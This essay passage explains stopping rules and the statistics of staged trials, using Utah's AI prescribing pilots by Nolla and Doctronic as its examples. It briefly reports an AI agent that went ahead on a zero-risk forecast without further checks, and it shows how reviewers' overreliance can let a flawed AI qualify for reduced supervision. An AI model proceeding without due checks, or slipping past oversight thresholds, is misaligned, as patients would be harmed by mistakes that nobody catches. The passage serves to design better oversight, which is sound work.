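A stopping rule, set before the trial, specifies which results will end the trial, which will send it back a stage, and who has the authority to decide. Without one, planners can keep trying until they get a good result. A strategy that fails 3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of no failures in 100 cases. If planners make ten such attempts without changing the strategy, the chance that at least one has no failures is 39 percent. The report on a trial should therefore include every attempt.

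When $n$ independent cases produce no failures, the highest failure rate consistent with the record at 95 percent confidence is

$$r=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A hundred cases without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3 percent, and 500 put it at about 0.6 percent. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. A single failure in 100 cases raises the limit from about 3 percent to 4.7 percent.

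### Utah's prescribing pilot

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. Its app scores the severity of a patient's acne from photographs, then chooses among eight topical medicines, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so most mistakes should be mild and reversible.

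| Patients | Physicians' review | Limit on the failure rate if nothing has failed |
|---|---|---:|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it reaches a pharmacy | 3.0% after 100 |
| Next 400 | Every prescription, weekly, after the AI has sent it | 0.6% after 500 |
| All later patients | A monthly sample of at least 10 percent | Depends on the number sampled |

The first stage produces evidence while physicians can still stop a bad prescription. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that two physicians review each prescription. To advance, the AI must agree with the reviewers at least 95 percent of the time and miss no "hard stops", cases that it must pass to a physician. A severe adverse event pauses the AI's independent prescribing and brings back full review. The company's medical adviser said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial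 intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

The 95 percent condition allows five disagreements in 100 cases. It is still fairly strict, since an AI whose true agreement rate was 90 percent would pass only about 6 percent of the time. The condition on hard stops may be much weaker than it sounds. Reasons for a hard stop include pregnancy and severe acne, and if only five of the first 100 patients have such a reason, an AI that catches all five could still miss 45 percent of similar patients in future. The company could get better evidence by submitting invented cases that should trigger a hard stop.

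In the last stage, a sample can easily miss rare mistakes. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are dangerous, a random sample of 100 has only a 41 percent chance of including any of the five.

Utah has already had to correct this kind of arithmetic in an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The pilot could at first advance after 250 renewals in total, but the state now requires 250 in each group of medicines. If 250 renewals produce no failures, the overall failure rate is below 1.2 percent, but if only ten of them were for one group, that group's failure rate could be as high as 26 percent.

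The pilot has also met opposition from doctors. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state kept the pilot running but removed two drugs from it. In Nolla's pilot, a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

About three months after Doctronic's launch, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and physicians were still approving every renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet, because the state had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later stages. Measuring safety first protects patients, but a trial that measures only safety can't show whether a strategy is worth adopting.

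### When a clean trial says little

The arithmetic works only with many independent cases that resemble the ones to come. A government can't negotiate the same peace treaty 100 times. It can test parts of the plan, such as whether monitors can inspect a border, but the treaty may still fail because of how the parts interact. Some trials that look large also have too few independent cases. If 500 patients attend five clinics, and success depends on how each clinic is run, the trial has only five independent cases.

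Opponents can learn from a trial too. A rival may ignore a company's low prices in one town, study them, and respond only when the company expands across the country. The small trial then produces a good record while giving the rival time to prepare. A trial with ordinary users also provides little evidence about deliberate attacks. In Doctronic's case, an outside red team found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use, although the state judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Planners should therefore repeat the search for an opponent's best reply after each stage, assuming the opponent has seen the results.

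A trial can miss harms that appear late. If 500 patients join evenly over a year, only 250 of them will have been observed for six months by the end. If no harm is seen, the rate of harm within six months can be put below about 1.2 percent, instead of the 0.6 percent possible if all 500 had been observed that long. The trial also gives no evidence about harm that takes two years to appear. Forecasts can't reliably fill this gap, because Zhao and colleagues found that several models missed many more risks when predicting more than one step ahead. If a strategy could plausibly cause late harms, the planner has to wait longer between stages or keep the number of people exposed small.

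Some harm also never enters the records. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory about when harm happens with one about when somebody records it. As long as the recording works, the two theories predict the same data, so more data cannot show which is right. A clinic that counts only the patients who attend will miss those who have given up on it, unless someone contacts them.

### What a human approver adds

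A human approver can know things the AI was never told, such as a patient's unrecorded allergy or a minister's private promise to an ally. The approver can also reject a plan that meets its stated goal in an unacceptable way, and can be held responsible for the decision. But a signature is not a check if nobody has examined the case. Every prescription in Nolla's pilot carries a clinician's name, but in the last stage physicians may leave up to 90 percent of them unreviewed.

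Approvers who do read the case may still rely too much on the AI. Questioning a single AI did not make people more accurate in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, and expert reviewers in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* overrated AI-written research ideas. AI agents can make a similar mistake, such as one described by Zhao and colleagues that received a forecast of zero risk and went ahead without checking further.

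Overreliance can also make an AI look safer in a trial than it is. Suppose an AI chooses the wrong treatment for ten of 100 patients. Physicians who make their own choice first might disagree with all ten, which puts agreement at 90 percent and keeps the AI under full review. If they read the AI's choice first and accept five of the wrong choices, agreement rises to 95 percent and the AI qualifies for less supervision.

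Approvers can guard against this by writing down their own decision before seeing the AI's, at least for a random sample of cases. Planners can also add known mistakes to the queue. If an approver lets through eight of 20 planted mistakes, and the AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases, about 2 percent of all cases will be wrong after approval, provided the real mistakes are as easy to spot as the planted ones.
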